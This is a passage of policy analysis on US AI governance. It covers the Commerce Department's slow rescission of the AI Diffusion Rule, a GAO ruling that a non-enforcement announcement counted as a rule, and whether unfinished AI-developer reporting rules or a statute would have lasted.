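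BIS took 555 days to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). What seems to be the same draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, keeping the most contested feature of the rule it was to replace (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)). A BIS plan described by Miller & Chevalier then set a target of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted renting chips abroad.

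In the meantime, the rule was law but nobody enforced it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether BIS should have reported its announcement to Congress, as agencies must do with new rules. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May.

Commerce had argued that the press release only started a process, and that it could decide for itself how to use its enforcement staff. GAO accepted this for the planned repeal, because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to carry it out, but not for the instruction to staff. It held that the instruction was itself a rule because it applied to every company, was forward-looking and was not a draft. GAO refused to apply an exception for internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, because the instruction suspended companies'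 licensing and reporting duties and Commerce itself had predicted a "significant positive impact" on the market.

One GAO precedent, from January 2026, is especially relevant to the reporting rule. The agency that supervises credit unions had issued a press statement that it would no longer require some of them to report income from overdraft fees, and GAO found that dropping this requirement also counted as a rule. If BIS had finished its AI reporting rule and then announced that developers could stop sending notices, GAO would very likely have told it to submit the announcement to Congress.

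That would not have restored the notices. Lawyers at Pillsbury noted after the decision that BIS had not submitted its press release or said whether it would, and BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced for another six months. Congress could have overturned the non-enforcement policy only with Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Final status did have some effects that an abandoned proposal would not have had. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their deals against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case and a press release gives uncertain protection. BIS also had to review the text before repealing it and decide which parts to keep. Morrison Foerster reports that the agency kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

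### How far the comparison goes

The AI Diffusion Rule was an export control, so BIS could issue it without a proposal and repeal it in another interim final rule. Repealing the reporting rule would have taken longer, because BIS would normally have had to publish a draft and take comments first. But BIS could still have stopped enforcing the reporting rule in a day, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

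Companies also did not yet have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's main requirements when BIS shelved it, so keeping it would have disrupted more business than dropping it. The cloud rule would have been in a similar position in May 2025, with its compliance date still more than six months away, but developers would already have sent notices under the reporting rule in January and April and set up a routine for answering questions.

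Opposition to the reporting rule was milder, too, since none of the leading developers that commented had rejected mandatory reporting in principle. BIS might have left a finished reporting rule alone, or cut it to one report a year, if nobody with influence had asked for a bigger change.

A more recent decision suggests that the Trump administration would not have enforced a reporting rule for long. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft of Trump's June 2026 order on access to advanced models had reporting requirements for developers that would have resembled Biden's, but the White House softened them before he signed it. Officials had evidently considered such reports, and those who wanted less reporting prevailed. A finished reporting rule would probably have produced two or three rounds of notices and at least one set of answers before BIS stopped asking for reports or stopped enforcing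 the rule. The text might have stayed in the regulations for some time after that. The cloud rule would probably have produced no identity checks.

Because of the delay, the government missed several months of information, and the Trump administration had no finished rules to repeal. Finishing the rules in December would not have created a lasting system. The order was too weak to survive a successor who disliked it, but that is true of almost every executive order, and faster work by BIS would not have changed it.

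### Should BIS have hurried?

Some of the delay was defensible. No federal agency had written a standing reporting rule for AI developers before, and the cloud draft did not state which AI models providers had to report. A final rule with that gap would have invited a lawsuit. The AI Diffusion Rule suggests that skipping consultation is risky. BIS took formal comments from companies only after issuing the binding text, and four months later a new administration shelved the rule as unworkable. BIS did propose its connected-vehicles rule before finalizing it, and that rule is still in force. But it also had much more Republican support, so these two cases cannot show that consultation made the difference.

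This defense justifies less of the reporting rule's delay, because BIS took more than seven months after the survey to begin a 30-day consultation. Bullock's point that officials would learn what to ask only by collecting reports is also a reason to have started earlier. If BIS had issued a rule in the summer of 2024, it would have had two or three rounds of reporting, and time to correct its questions, before the change of government.

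### Were the duties excessive?

Others think the order asked for too much. The Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* quotes Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, as saying that the order had inhibited experimentation and created a "litany of vague and burdensome" rules. That description fits the cloud draft well. It fits the reporting draft less well. BIS's open-ended questions were certainly vague, but only a few very rich companies would have had to report. Neither rule took effect, so neither can have inhibited much experimentation, except perhaps by making companies cautious in advance.

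*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no agency has the authority to impose "upstream restrictions" on frontier AI. It cites a policy brief by Ashley Mehra for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, and interprets the Defense Production Act as a law for keeping the military supplied with critical materials. The conclusion may be true of restrictions such as a license to train a model, but the reporting proposal contained no restrictions, and the power to demand information is the broadest in the act. Bullock quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote in 2021 that this power is "clearly written" and strong but predicted that using it on AI companies would be controversial.

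Even if the duties were excessive, leaving the drafts unfinished was a poor way to deal with them, because BIS never had to explain which parts went too far. The next official who wants such a rule will therefore start with the same drafts and the same objections.

### Would a statute have lasted?

Supporters of reporting were already asking for a law. Bullock wrote that "in an ideal world" Congress would explicitly authorize the system. An article from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), is titled "Why Congress Should Codify Reporting Requirements". A law would have avoided most of the threats described above. Neither Trump nor BIS could have revoked it, and opponents would have needed a majority in each house and probably 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it.

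But Biden could not pass a law by himself, and Congress had not passed any major AI legislation by the time he left office. The fair comparison is with what a president could have done alone in October 2023. Biden could have set a deadline for final rules and told BIS to repeat the survey every quarter until the rules were final. Both steps would have produced more information during his term, but Trump could have canceled either on his first day.

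A statute that merely gives officials a power has an effect only as long as they choose to use it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act outlasted Biden's order, but as far as is known, officials have not used it for another survey of AI developers. A more durable law would require companies to report and set the deadlines itself. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A governor who disliked that law could decline to punish violations, but developers would still be legally required to publish the reports.
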